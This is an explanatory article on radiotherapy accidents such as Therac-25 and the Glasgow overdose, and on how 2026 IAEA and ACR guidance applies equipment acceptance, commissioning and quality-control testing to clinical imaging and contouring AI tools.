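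AECL's testing of the Therac-25 was inadequate both before the machine reached any hospital and after the repairs. Even in 1987, an FDA reviewer found that the test results AECL had submitted to prove that one correction worked actually showed that it did not. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

A hospital's acceptance tests would probably have missed the Tyler fault. The centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident, and a careful tester would probably have typed too slowly to trigger the fault. J. A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute, quoted by Leveson and Turner, thought that few physicists had the time or resources to assess an accelerator's whole safety design. He suggested that an independent panel analyse each new type before hospitals used it. The best protection was the separate turntable device that Hamilton's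 consultant had recommended in 1985, and a circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse. AECL announced both in February 1987.

### North Staffordshire, 1982 to 1991

The North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in Stoke-on-Trent gave 1,045 patients between 5 and 30 per cent less radiation than their doctors had prescribed, according to UK government guidance on radiotherapy safety. The underdosing began when the hospital introduced a computerised planning system and started using isocentric treatment, in which the tumour, rather than the skin, lies at a fixed distance from the radiation source. The skin is then closer to the source, where the beam is stronger, so the exposure must be shorter. Holmberg (2007), in *Accident prevention in radiotherapy*, explains that the planning system already made this correction, but the staff did not know that and made it again by hand.

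The size of the error follows from the inverse-square law, by which radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source. Suppose staff normally place the skin 100 cm from the source. For an isocentric treatment of a tumour 10 cm deep, the skin is 90 cm away and the correction is roughly (90/100)², or 0.81. Applying the correction twice makes the dose 19 per cent too low. The shortfall is about 10 per cent for a tumour 5 cm deep and about 28 per cent for one 15 cm deep, which fits the official range.

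The mistake came to light in December 1991, after about nine years. Patients' reactions were unlikely to reveal it, because an underdose does not burn the skin and a tumour that grows back might have done so anyway. The health authorities appointed two outside doctors to review the cases and set up an independent inquiry (Hansard, 1992). The inquiry singled out the principal physicist for an "error of professional judgement", The Independent reported when she returned to her job. That finding explains how the mistake began better than why it lasted, since the hospital had no procedures for accepting a planning system and one person's misunderstanding could therefore go unexamined for years.

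Commissioning would have found the error, although the official guidance describes the gap as one of acceptance. The planning system calculated correctly, so it would have passed a test against its specification. The hospital needed an end-to-end test in which the usual staff worked out the exposure in the usual way. If the testers had sent the planning system's figures straight to the machine, the dose would have been right and they would have missed the mistake. Holmberg also recommends an independent check of each patient's treatment time, which would have caught the error only if the checker had not made the extra correction too.

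### Springfield and the wrong-baseline problem, 2004 to 2009

In 2004 CoxHealth, a hospital group in Springfield, Missouri, began using a system from the German company Brainlab that treats small tumours with narrow beams. CoxHealth's chief physicist chose the wrong detector to measure the beams, according to the hospital's statement in Fierce Healthcare's *CoxHealth announces some BrainLAB stereotactic radiation therapy patients received increased radiation dose*. The New York Times' *The Radiation Boom* (2010) reported that the physicist had not realised that narrow beams need a different calibration from ordinary ones.

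The usual mistake in measuring narrow beams is to use a detector that is too wide. Part of it lies outside the beam, so its reading is too low. The planning system then underestimates the beam's strength and sets too long an exposure. If a detector registers two-thirds of the true output, the patient receives one and a half times the intended dose. The Springfield overdose averaged about 50 per cent and affected 76 patients, according to AuntMinnie's *Missouri hospital admits to radiation therapy overdoses*.

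Hospital staff checked the machine during those five years with the same tool the original physicist had used and found no problem, a hospital executive told the Southeast Missourian. A detector that registers two-thirds of the true output at commissioning will register two-thirds again four years later, so the output will appear unchanged. Routine QC cannot detect an error made at commissioning because it only checks whether the machine has changed since then. More frequent checks or a tighter tolerance would not have revealed the error. Retesting an AI model against a reference set has the same weakness if the set's "known answers" are wrong. The executive also said that no patients had shown alarming symptoms, so their condition gave no warning either.

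Another physicist discovered the calibration error in September 2009 while training on the system, according to the consultancy ThinkReliability. A second physicist with a suitable detector could have found it in 2004, before the first treatment, as could an outside auditor with dosimeters small enough for the beams.

A hospital in Toulouse, France, had already made a similar mistake. Its physicist measured very small beams with a detector of 0.6 cubic centimetres, according to *Preventing Accidental Exposures from New External Beam Radiation Therapy Technologies* (International Commission on Radiological Protection, 2009). The error affected 145 patients, most of them only slightly, but the largest overdose was about 200 per cent. The vendor found the error when it reviewed calibration files from hospitals across Europe, and told the hospital in April 2007. CoxHealth used its own wrong data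 for nearly two and a half years after that, so either the warning did not reach CoxHealth or nobody there acted on it.

Smaller errors of this kind are harder to find. An Australian centre measured one property of a beam wrongly in July 2004 and entered the result in its planning system. It underdosed several hundred patients by up to 5 per cent before someone noticed the error two years later, according to *News and Events*. A 5 per cent error is at the limit of what an end-to-end phantom test would reject, although a hospital that investigated every difference above 3 per cent should have found it.

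### Glasgow, 2006

In May 2005 the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow upgraded the system that stores treatment data and passes them to the accelerator. Before then, staff had copied the data by hand. The upgraded system transferred them electronically for most treatments, but the centre kept the paper form for some, including irradiation of the whole brain and spine, which it gave only about six times a year.

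According to ICRP, the planning system used under the old procedure calculated the monitor units for a dose of 1 Gy, and staff multiplied the result by the dose for each session. Under the new procedure, the system calculated the monitor units for the full dose. In late 2005 a junior planner used the new calculation for a teenage patient with a brain tumour but wrote the result on the old form. A radiographer then multiplied it by the dose for each session, as the old procedure required.

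| | Dose used in the planning system's calculation | Multiplied by hand by | Dose to the head per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old procedure | 1 Gy | 1.75 | 1.75 Gy |
| New procedure | 1.75 Gy | – | 1.75 Gy |
| What happened | about 1.67 Gy | 1.75 | 2.92 Gy |

The figure in the last row is 1.67 instead of 1.75 because the planner also entered the wrong number of sessions. A more senior planner checked the calculation and missed both mistakes. The Scottish Executive's *Unintended overexposure of patient Lisa Norris during radiotherapy treatment* (2006) dates the overexposure to 5–31 January 2006, when the patient, who was 15, had 19 of the 20 planned sessions, each with a dose 67 per cent too high. Her head received about 55.5 Gy instead of the 35 Gy planned for the full course, which accounts for the overall overdose of 58 per cent reported in 4NI's *Radiation overdose report identifies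 'critical error'* (2006).

The centre found the error only because the same planner repeated it for another patient and the checker noticed. The first patient died nine months after the accident. When the official report came out soon afterwards, the cause of her death was not yet known.

Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose* said the report on the Glasgow accident gave "a single erroneous entry" on paperwork as the "principal cause". Ten years later, the Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* (2016), on a different accident, described the Glasgow accident as "a combination of failures in what should have been a robust quality system". The later description explains more, because apart from a mistake in the number of sessions, the entry would have been correct under the new procedure, and the centre was using the old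 and new procedures at the same time. The centre was also short of staff. ICRP puts the number of radiotherapy physics staff in Scotland at less than 60 per cent of the recommended level.

Recommissioning failed here. The upgraded software worked, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem. The centre needed to identify every treatment that still used the paper form and have the usual staff take at least one through the whole process. A small dosimeter on the patient's skin could have shown the overdose at the first treatment session. Holmberg thinks that a truly independent calculation might have prevented the accident.

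A new technique did still more harm at a hospital in Épinal, also in France. In 2004 the hospital began replacing the metal wedges that grade the dose across a beam with a moving jaw that has the same effect. Its software for independent calculations could not handle the new technique, and readings from dosimeters on the skin became harder to interpret, so the hospital dropped both checks. Some planners misread the abbreviations on the English-language screen and calculated for metal wedges, which needed more monitor units. At least 23 patients received 20 to 35 per cent too much radiation, and four had died as a result by September 2006. ICRP concludes that a hospital should adapt a check or design a new one before dropping the old one. The same applies when a hospital upgrades a scanner whose images an AI model analyses.

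### Checks that repeat the same mistake

According to ICRP, if two people independently determine a beam's dose and agree within 5 per cent, a major error is extremely unlikely to go unnoticed, because both would have to make a similar error in the same direction. This reasoning holds only if the two people do not share a method, a detector or a false belief. In Edinburgh in September 2015, a planner calculating a dose by hand got twice the correct figure. The Scottish Government found that a second planner did a similar calculation and got the same wrong answer.

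Checking by a different method may reveal an error that nobody is looking for. The American radiotherapy society ASTRO describes a clinic that had commissioned its planning system with wrong data. During a second check, a different physicist removed the outlines of the patient supports from the plan, because the checking software would have treated them as tissue. The result exposed an error in the dose calculation, and the clinic began an independent audit. The auditors estimated that this error alone had made patients' doses wrong by about 15 per cent. The original physicist had also entered incorrect calibration data.

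Hospitals need to take such discrepancies seriously even when the vendor offers a reassuring explanation. ICRP describes a clinic where the measured output of two identical applicators for radiotherapy during surgery differed by 20 per cent. The vendor's engineer thought the physicists had measured wrongly, but the vendor later realised it had supplied the wrong calibration file for one applicator.

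Independent measurement can also limit the harm from a fault that the machine's own safeguards miss. During the daily check one morning, staff at a Belgian hospital found that an accelerator's output was more than 10 per cent too low, and they cancelled further treatments. The machine's internal interlock had not reacted because its tolerance had been too wide since installation, when a technician apparently widened it while adjusting the beam and forgot to reset it. Three patients treated the previous afternoon had received 12 per cent too little radiation.

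### What changed afterwards

The FDA responded to the Therac-25 accidents by telling AECL to repeat rigorous testing after every software modification, which the company had not intended to do, and to prepare a plan for testing changes once they were installed. The accidents later led the FDA to improve its reporting system and extend its procedures to cover software. At the time, only manufacturers and importers had to report serious injuries from devices. Since 1990, as Leveson and Turner note, American hospitals have had to report them too.

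The IAEA published a protocol for acceptance testing of treatment planning systems in 2007 and another for commissioning them in 2008. After the Glasgow accident, the Scottish Executive announced inspections of all five of Scotland's cancer centres. In its 2009 recommendations, the ICRP requires recommissioning after software updates. It also asks hospitals to commission changes in procedures and in the allocation of tasks, and then to check them regularly.

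The response in Springfield was mostly local. CoxHealth added safeguards and assigned more trained staff to monitor its radiation equipment. Patients and families filed 66 lawsuits, some also naming Brainlab, according to *CoxHealth in Missouri Settles Third of Radiation Overdose Cases* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Designers have been less consistent about keeping safeguards separate from the software they protect against. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson writes that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those too.

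## The 2026 guidelines that apply equipment testing to imaging AI

Two sets of instructions for testing imaging AI in hospitals appeared in May 2026. The IAEA issued a guideline for medical physicists, and the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a shorter document for radiology practices. Both call for hospitals to test a tool on their own patients instead of relying on the vendor's figures. They differ on who should lead the testing, and neither is clear about how much of it to repeat when the vendor changes the model.

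### How the proposal developed

Physicists first raised the problem about computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and other scans. In *Quality assurance and training procedures for computer-aided detection and diagnosis systems* (2013), Huo, Summers and colleagues on an AAPM subcommittee pointed out that no quality-assurance requirements existed for such software in clinical use. They wanted users to know when its performance changed, intentionally or not. They meant their recommendations as a list of work for future AAPM task groups, though they thought hospitals could adopt some at once.

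*Artificial intelligence-based clinical decision support in modern medical physics* (Mahadevaiah, RV and colleagues, 2020) applied the physicists' sequence of tests to AI. It also called for hospitals to select tools more carefully, because clinicians ignore output they do not trust or cannot act on. A Belgian paper, *Procurement, commissioning and QA of AI based solutions* (2021), extended the steps for introducing radiological equipment to cover AI. It suggests that a hospital could predict a tool's local performance from published studies of similar patients, and otherwise test the tool on local or simulated cases. Using published studies takes little work, but the studies cannot show whether the hospital's own scanner sends the right images to the tool.

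In *AAPM task group report 273*, which covers AI that helps doctors interpret images, Hadjiiski, Cha and colleagues (2023) ask developers to announce every update and hospitals to test the tool after each one. They also suggest tracking simple measures, such as the number of marks the software puts on each image. How fast a hospital must respond to a deviation depends on what the tool does. The hospital should correct a deviation in an autonomous triage tool immediately, but a deviation in a tool that only gives a second opinion may be less urgent.

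Task Group 416 followed, to work out quality assurance and user training in more detail. In the group's introductory commentary, Mahmood and colleagues propose thoroughly reassessing high-risk tools every year, which may mean repeating the acceptance tests on both the vendor's and the hospital's reference sets. The group does not appear to have published its full recommendations yet.

These documents agree closely, partly because some of the same people wrote them. Huo also worked on both of the later AAPM papers, and Andre Dekker, a co-author of the 2020 paper, helped draft the IAEA guideline. The IAEA calls its recommendations expert opinion. Support for the method still comes mostly from experience with equipment. There are no audits like IROC's phantom audits to show how often a commissioned AI tool is wrong.

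### The IAEA's tests before clinical use

Seven professional bodies, including the AAPM and ESTRO, endorsed the IAEA guideline. The guideline includes a model card template in which the vendor describes the tool's version, the images it requires, the patients in its training data, its performance in different groups, and the uses it is unsuitable for. The hospital can write these details into its specification.

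The physicist's team first installs the tool in a test environment, separate from the systems clinicians use. They confirm that it runs, check that it can handle a realistic workload and record how long it takes to process a fixed number of images.

Suppose the tool flags bleeding inside the skull, and the vendor promises a sensitivity of 92 per cent on its own reference set. In acceptance testing, the physicist runs that set through the installed tool and expects the same result. A lower figure points to a fault in the installation or the product, which the hospital and the vendor must resolve together. The IAEA's guidance is not entirely consistent about which cases to use, since its overview of acceptance testing adds cases from the hospital, while its detailed instructions use only the vendor's. Keeping the hospital's cases for commissioning is better, because a failure in acceptance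 testing is then easier to explain.

Some vendors let a hospital adjust the model with its own data. The physicist must then repeat the acceptance test, because the model that passed has changed. Its score on the vendor's cases should stay broadly the same. If the bleeding tool now finds 75 per cent of the bleeds in those cases instead of 92, the hospital's patients or scanners may differ considerably from those the vendor used, and the regulator's authorisation may not cover the adjusted model. The IAEA warns against "major differences" but does not say how large a difference counts as major.

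For commissioning, the hospital needs cases that nobody used to tune the model. The IAEA applies this rule to patients as well as images. If a patient had three head scans and one was used for tuning, the hospital must leave the other two out of commissioning.

The cases should cover all the scanners, protocols and patient groups that the tool will be used with, and both novices and experienced staff should take part. The physicist also tries poor-quality images and patients outside the intended group to see how the tool performs. The test design depends on the tool's purpose. If the hospital bought it to save time, the team compares the workflow with and without it. Testing a tool that improves image quality may require phantoms, while testing a diagnostic tool requires past cases with known answers.

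### How many cases are enough

The IAEA sets no minimum number of cases, because the right number depends on the tool, its use and the hospital's data. For a diagnostic tool, it suggests collecting about a year of past cases, though the period varies with the disease.

A year's scans may be enough to estimate the tool's overall sensitivity but too few to reveal a weakness on one scanner. Suppose the hospital finds 150 cases of bleeding in a year and the tool flags 135 of them. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent, and the true figure probably lies between about 84 and 94 per cent. If only 30 of those cases came from the emergency department's scanner and the tool flagged 27, its sensitivity there is also 90 per cent, but the probable range widens to between 73 and 98 per cent. The tool could be missing a quarter of the bleeds on that scanner without the test showing it.

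The IAEA could have asked hospitals to decide how precise a result they need and calculate the number of cases from that, since one number would not suit every tool. It does say that hospitals with too few patients can borrow test sets or results from similar hospitals, or look for suitable public data. Borrowed cases help to measure the model, but they don't test it on images from the hospital's own scanners.

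### Checks while the tool is in use

Before releasing the tool, the team lists what could go wrong and scores each risk, much as radiotherapy departments do, and uses the scores to choose the QC tests. For each test, the physicist writes down what it measures, how large a deviation requires a response and what staff must then do, such as note the deviation and carry on or withdraw the tool at once. Each hospital has to set its own limits, because the IAEA gives no general ones for AI like the 3, 2 and 1 per cent for an accelerator's output.

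Some routine checks rerun the commissioning cases to confirm that the software still gives the same results. Others use recent patients, because a fixed set cannot reveal drift. For a mammography tool, the IAEA suggests automatically comparing its results with the human reader's for the last 100 patients. It also suggests monitoring how much clinicians interact with a tool, because those who interact with it less than they used to may have become complacent and need a reminder to check its output.

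The physicist has to choose how many recent patients to include in each check. Including more patients reduces false alarms caused by chance, but it takes longer to notice a fault. Suppose the hospital sees 12 bleeds a month and investigates whenever the tool's measured sensitivity falls below 80 per cent. If the true sensitivity stays at 90 per cent, a monthly check will raise a false alarm about 11 per cent of the time, or slightly more than once a year. Checking 36 bleeds every three months reduces this to about one false alarm in ten years, but a fault that begins just after one check can go undetected for three months.

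Staff also need to check the output for individual patients. If the tool's answer looks wrong, a doctor can ask a colleague for a second opinion or run another AI tool on the same images. The IAEA wants staff to record whether each check passed and link each result to the patient. A cluster of failures may then reveal a group of patients for whom the tool works badly, and staff can add those cases to later tests.

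Automated checks can fail without anyone noticing, as the Belgian accelerator's interlock did when its tolerance was too wide. The IAEA therefore tells hospitals to test the monitoring program itself by finding out what happens when it crashes and regularly feeding it data that should trigger an alarm. For the bleeding tool, the physicist could insert a batch of results with far too many missed bleeds and check whether anyone receives a warning. Ideally, clinicians could not use an AI tool while its monitoring is off.

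Automated testing does not work for every tool. Some AI programs generate an image to spare the patient a further scan, so there is no real scan to compare it with. For these programs, the IAEA recommends manual tests, for example with phantoms.

### What to repeat after an update

In its introduction to acceptance and commissioning, the IAEA says that after an update the physicist "will lead a new round" of both. Five pages later, it says the physicist should consult the manufacturer and "may need to" repeat the acceptance test. There it requires new commissioning only if the tool or its surroundings have changed "in a major way", and it does not define "major". A new scanner that supplies the tool with images, for example, may require recommissioning.

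The stricter rule is safer and matches the ICRP's rule for radiotherapy software. Under the weaker rule, a hospital would often have to rely on the vendor's judgment that a change was minor.

The hospital could follow the stricter rule without months of work each time, because it has already stored its acceptance and commissioning cases with their answers, and rerunning them takes mostly computer time. If the results are unchanged, a short trial on current patients might be enough. Otherwise, the physicist would repeat the full commissioning. This would work only if someone kept adding recent cases, because a new version could perform well on old cases but badly on images from a scanner the hospital bought last month.

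The IAEA also asks for a rollback plan in case moving the tool from the test environment to the clinical one fails. The IT department restores the earlier state, possibly losing any data produced in the meantime, and the team fixes the problem and repeats acceptance and commissioning. The plan does not cover the case where an update installs without error but the tool starts missing bleeds three weeks later. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital cannot restore the old version itself, so the contract should require the vendor to keep that version available.

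Staff also need to be able to work without the tool. They may have to return to an older program or do the task by hand, and some may have lost the skill. For critical tools, the IAEA suggests rehearsing this like a fire drill.

The same problem arises when a hospital retires a tool for good. A triage program may have been reordering the worklist of radiologists who didn't know it existed. The team should therefore identify every process that depends on the tool and try removing it in the test environment first. The team then deletes the tool from every device, so that nobody uses it by accident, and archives its QC records.

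### The American College of Radiology's parameter

The ACR wrote its practice parameter with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The society's announcement, SIIM (2026), calls the document an "operating manual" and says the ACR council approved it in early May. The main requirements, listed in ACR (2026), include a governance group, an inventory of AI tools with their versions, local acceptance testing, and monitoring with rules for when to stop using a tool. The more detailed comparison below uses the text put to the council, which may differ from the published version.

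| | IAEA | ACR |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the vendor's cases | Yes | No separate step |
| Test on local cases | Yes, excluding any used for tuning | Yes, against criteria agreed beforehand |
| After a new version | A new round of tests, or perhaps only part of one | More user training; continuous monitoring |
| Rollback | Plan for a failed installation | Criteria recorded in advance |
| Leadership | Medical physicist and physician together | Governance group that includes an imaging physician |
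| Legally binding | No | No |

The ACR's "local acceptance testing" is closer to what the IAEA calls commissioning. The ACR has no separate test on the vendor's cases, so a practice that gets poor results cannot easily tell whether the installation is faulty or the model does not suit its patients. The ACR also lets a practice test the tool after a few doctors have begun using it on patients. The IAEA's separate test environment is safer because a bad tool cannot affect anyone's care there.

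The ACR does more to ensure that hospitals learn about changes. The practice records each tool's version, deployment date and test results, and manufacturers should tell customers before they deploy a new version. Under the council text, manufacturers should also report changes in performance for particular groups of patients. Users need further training after each new version, but the text contains no express instruction for the practice to repeat its local tests. It relies on continuous monitoring, which detects a fault only after the tool has made mistakes on patients.

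The parameter does not cover AI that reconstructs images inside the scanner. This software can still affect the tools that later analyze those images, and the ACR makes physicists responsible for assessing that effect.

Practices may depart from the ACR document, which the ACR describes as educational. The ACR warns against treating it as a legal standard of care, as it does with its radiotherapy standard. The IAEA notes that its guidance does not represent a consensus of its member states. A hospital therefore has to follow these documents only if a law, an accreditor or a contract requires it. In Britain, RCR's *Post deployment monitoring guidance published* announces similar step-by-step advice for National Health Service departments on monitoring AI after installation and reporting safety problems.

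### The Assess-AI registry and the ARCH-AI badge

The ACR also runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares an AI tool's findings with the radiologists' reports. After details that identify the patient are removed, a large language model reads each report and extracts the radiologist's conclusion. If the AI tool flagged a bleed and the report mentions none, the case counts as a disagreement, and the hospital can examine it. The registry covers 12 uses, including bleeding in the skull, collapsed lungs and breast density. A hospital can compare its results with those of other sites that use AI for the same purpose, which would help it tell a local problem from a weakness that every user shares.

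Agreement with the radiologist's report does not prove that the tool is right. If both miss a bleed, the case counts as a success in the registry. If radiologists see the tool's output before writing their reports and begin to defer to it, agreement will rise even if accuracy does not. The hospital in Springfield had a similar problem when it rechecked its beams with the original tool. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a British trial of another monitoring service, found that agreement between radiologists and AI on chest X-rays stayed stable at one site and rose at the other. Such figures are hard to interpret. Hospitals need some cases with an independent answer, such as a later scan or a surgical finding.

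The requirements of ARCH-AI, the ACR's recognition programme, are much the same as the measures in the practice parameter. Practices that attest to meeting them receive a badge to display in their lobbies, according to Healthcare IT News' *ACR unveils new AI quality assurance program for radiology practices*. The badge shows that a practice has made a commitment, but it is much weaker evidence than an outside measurement such as an IROC phantom test.

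Full accreditation could be more demanding. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2026) reports that the ACR council agreed in May 2026 to develop a programme, but that the council must still approve the accreditation process. Tessa Cook, who chaired the committee that wrote the practice parameter, said accreditation would take time to build.

### Who should do the testing

The IAEA wants a medical physicist and a physician, such as a radiologist or radiation oncologist, to lead the team together. Physicists are well suited to the job because they already test the scanners that supply the images, know how to set a baseline, and are used to dealing with vendors. The Belgian paper describes them as a bridge between the manufacturer and the medical team. They also have experience with equipment whose inner workings they cannot inspect, and AAPM (2025) has issued guidance on how they should independently validate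 such "black box" systems in radiotherapy.

The ACR gives the decision to a governance group drawn from several professions, which an imaging physician must be able to lead. A document that is apparently an earlier ACR draft said only that physicists "may need to be involved" in introducing AI. The text put to the council gives them a much larger role, including local validation and help with rollback criteria, but still not the lead. Some descriptions of such groups omit physicists. For example, AHRA, an association of American imaging managers, lists the typical members as radiologists, computing specialists, compliance officers and quality staff.

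The ACR's arrangement has its own advantages. Deciding whether a faint shadow on a scan is a bleed is a radiologist's job, and designing the test takes statistical skill, which is why the ACR includes data scientists. Many physicists would need more training, as the IAEA itself acknowledged when it published earlier guidance on AI. Mauro Carrara, who heads its medical physics section, spoke of "a pressing need for a new curriculum".

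The IAEA and the ACR also differ on the manufacturer's role. The IAEA considers the manufacturer's representatives essential members of the team that introduces and validates a tool. The ACR expects a manufacturer to stay out of the governance group's discussions of its own product, and expects a doctor who has asked for a tool to withdraw from the decision on it. The ACR's rule is better for the final decision, but the testers will need the manufacturer's help to investigate a failure.

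Radiologists should probably define the right answers and decide how many missed cases are acceptable, and a physicist or data scientist should design the tests and keep the baseline. One named person should have the power to switch the tool off. Under the ACR council text, practices are to decide who that is, whereas the IAEA has the physicist discuss any deviation with the clinical team, which may take too long if a tool has begun to miss bleeds.

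Physicists also work mostly in radiology and radiotherapy. The IAEA considers its procedure broadly suitable for AI that does not use images, but a hospital that buys a program to predict sepsis may have no physicist involved in the project.

### Shared laboratories

Many hospitals could not do all this alone. TechTarget's *Exploring ACR's AI quality assurance program for radiology* describes building AI governance from scratch as unattainable for many healthcare organisations. The Mayo Clinic has a dedicated team, which has put 17 of the clinic's own radiology algorithms into use since 2019. Even there, the increased focus on monitoring is recent (Cook, Klug and colleagues, *State of the AI*, 2026). *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, recommends regional networks to support small hospitals. Ten of its participants were not monitoring AI, many because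 their projects were still at an early stage.

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), by Shah, Halamka and colleagues, proposed a more ambitious approach, in which a network of laboratories in the United States would test AI models and share the results. A laboratory with data from many hospitals could measure performance in small groups of patients more precisely than one hospital can, and vendors would not have to repeat the same test for every customer.

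The main objection to laboratory testing is that the laboratory tests a copy of the model, while patients depend on the version installed in their hospital, which has its own scanners, settings and threshold. The laboratory's report also goes out of date when the vendor updates the model. Supporters can reply that hospitals would still do a local check, which could be smaller if the laboratory had already done the expensive tests. The argument for ready-made beam models in radiotherapy is similar.

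Independence is harder to guarantee because the institutions best equipped to run a laboratory are large hospitals and technology companies, many of which develop AI or have commercial ties to its developers. Rules could stop a laboratory from testing its owners' products, but it might still test their competitors' products.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, took a more local approach in guidance issued with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in September 2025. The two organizations asked each hospital to oversee its own AI tools, monitor their quality and report safety problems confidentially. CHAI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, had earlier promoted assurance laboratories. The guidance is voluntary, though the Joint Commission could later make parts of it a condition of accreditation.

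Another way to share the work would be an audit like IROC's phantom audits. An AI laboratory could send each hospital scans to run through its installed tool, then mark the results against answers it had kept secret. This would reveal a wrong version, a badly chosen threshold or a faulty connection, even at a hospital with no data scientist. The laboratory would have to replace the scans regularly, in case vendors obtained them and trained their models on them. The audit would still miss problems with a hospital's own scanners and patients, so each hospital would also have to test the tool on some local cases.

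## AI contouring and daily-adapted radiotherapy: checking each patient's output

Radiotherapy departments began commissioning AI tools years before the IAEA published its procedure. Most of these tools draw contours, which are outlines of the tumour and nearby organs on the scan used to plan a patient's treatment. The planning system directs the dose at the outlined tumour and away from the outlined organs, so if an outline is wrong, radiation goes to the wrong place even when every later calculation is correct.

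Contouring six organs in the head and neck by hand can take up to 108 minutes, according to *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy*. In *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a commercial tool contoured 16 structures in 78 seconds. A clinician then reviews and corrects the tool's contours. NICE, which assesses treatments and technology for Britain's National Health Service, made this review a condition when it approved nine suppliers in 2023.

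In principle, inspecting each result before treatment protects patients even from a model that has changed without the hospital's knowledge. The protection depends on how well the reviewer notices and corrects errors.

### How a department tests a contouring tool

The department runs the tool on scans of its own patients and compares the tool's outlines with those drawn by clinicians. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) recommends at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol, including some from patients with metal implants, earlier surgery or an unusual body size.

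The usual measure of overlap is the Dice score, which is twice the volume the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so identical outlines score 1. If a doctor outlines 100 cm³, the tool outlines 110 cm³ and they share 95 cm³, the score is 190/210, or about 0.90.

Testers also measure distances between the two surfaces. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between them, and a common variant ignores the worst 5 per cent of points. The mean surface distance is the average gap. Two invented errors show why one measure is not enough:

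| Error | Dice | Hausdorff distance | Ignoring the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 200 cm³ bladder outlined perfectly, plus a stray 2 cm³ patch 60 mm away | 0.995 | Over 60 mm | 0 mm |
| An eye lens that fills four 2 mm slices, outlined on five | 0.89 | 2 mm | 2 mm |

The stray patch is the stranger mistake, but it has the better Dice score because the bladder is so large. The third measure misses it because the patch makes up only about 4 per cent of the outlined surface. The Hausdorff distance reveals the patch, but it also increases with harmless differences, such as how far an outline of the lung follows the small airways. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore recommends using several measures together with inspection by eye, and notes that none of the measures has an agreed pass mark.

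The reference outline is uncertain too, because clinicians draw the same organ differently. The guidance suggests using a consensus outline or one that at least two clinicians have checked, but both are less certain standards than a calibrated dose.

Geometric agreement is also a poor measure of harm, so testers calculate how the dose would differ. The dose can fall steeply near the edge of a target, so a small error there can matter more than a large one elsewhere. Barati and colleagues found that their tool often drew the oesophagus too short. The median difference in mean dose to the oesophagus was about 1 per cent of the prescription, but in a few patients it reached about 46 per cent. In one patient, the tool's outline of the liver agreed closely with the doctor's, but a small disagreement at the boundary changed the maximum dose inside it by about 23 per cent.

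Finally, the department should time contouring, including corrections. In *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six oncologists outlined 21 rectal cancer cases. They took 41 minutes per case by hand, 22 with their hospital's first AI tool and 17 with its successor. *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026) reports large time savings for healthy organs in a trial of 500 patients at five centres. Targets are harder to outline, because they include tissue where cancer may have spread invisibly. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey in German-speaking countries, only 40 per cent of those who used AI to outline targets said it saved them time.

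Testing a tool on 20 cases will reveal an organ that it usually gets wrong, but probably not a rare failure. If the tool fails badly on one patient in 50, a set of 20 will contain no failures about two-thirds of the time. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore treats visual review of every patient's contours as the main way to find these rare failures.

### From the 2020 survey to current guidance

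Departments were already relying on that review when Brouwer, Dinkla and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning applications in radiation oncology*, surveyed medical physicists, mostly in Europe. Of 213 respondents, 37 per cent used AI in their clinics, mainly for contouring. In 86 per cent of cases, people checked the output in daily use. Other safeguards were much less common:

| Practice | Share of those who answered |
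|---|---|
| Judged the tool's output by eye during commissioning | 51% |
| Used objective measures during commissioning | 32% |
| Analysed the risks before clinical use | 22% |
| Did regular QC | 15% |
| Did no regular QC | 39% |

Only 80 people answered the questions on QC, and some of them were still preparing to use AI, so the figures are rough. But they show that many departments had few other checks to catch an error the reviewer missed.

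The Royal College of Radiologists now asks departments to write down which patients, scan types and treatments the tool is approved for, and to collect examples of its mistakes to train reviewers. Departments should also rerun the tool on a local library of test scans at least once a year and after any change to the imaging system. If the vendor or hospital retrains the model, the department should test it again, with more testing for larger changes.

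The guidance also warns that a contouring model may perform differently after a change in the computer's hardware, memory or supporting software, even if the model itself is unchanged. A department should therefore rerun its test library after moving the tool to a new server. It should also archive the tool's original output files, because other systems can remove the version number when they pass the data on.

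A joint guideline from ESTRO and the AAPM requires rigorous clinical validation and quality assurance, according to Wang and colleagues. At ESTRO's 2026 congress, Gerd Heilemann of the Medical University of Vienna argued for using commissioning to look for the conditions in which a tool fails, instead of relying on average scores. He recommended silent running, then a phased introduction with monitoring for drift. This was one speaker's proposal, but recent tests of software upgrades strongly support looking beyond averages.

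### What changed after an upgrade

Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality*, tested three versions of a Siemens contouring tool on 109 patients at a Tokyo hospital. To save work, they first compared each version's outlines with the previous version's, then compared only the changed outlines with doctors' outlines.

Nine of 28 structures had changed by more than the researchers' strict limits. The brain and bladder outlines improved. The rectum's average Dice score stayed at 0.85, but its average Hausdorff distance rose from 7.6 to 11.3 mm. The worst case rose from 11.6 to 56.8 mm because the new version had outlined a separate patch of tissue that was clearly not rectum. The vendor's documents did not mention the deterioration. More commonly used limits would have missed the change in the bladder.

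Barati and colleagues reran 75 of their commissioning cases after an upgrade at a Texas cancer hospital. Most average scores stayed the same or improved slightly, but in one patient the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. The researchers, one of whom works for the vendor, reported this failure separately so that the averages would not hide it. They also rejected the tool's breast outlines, as they had with the old version. In one case it had labelled a shoulder as the breast.

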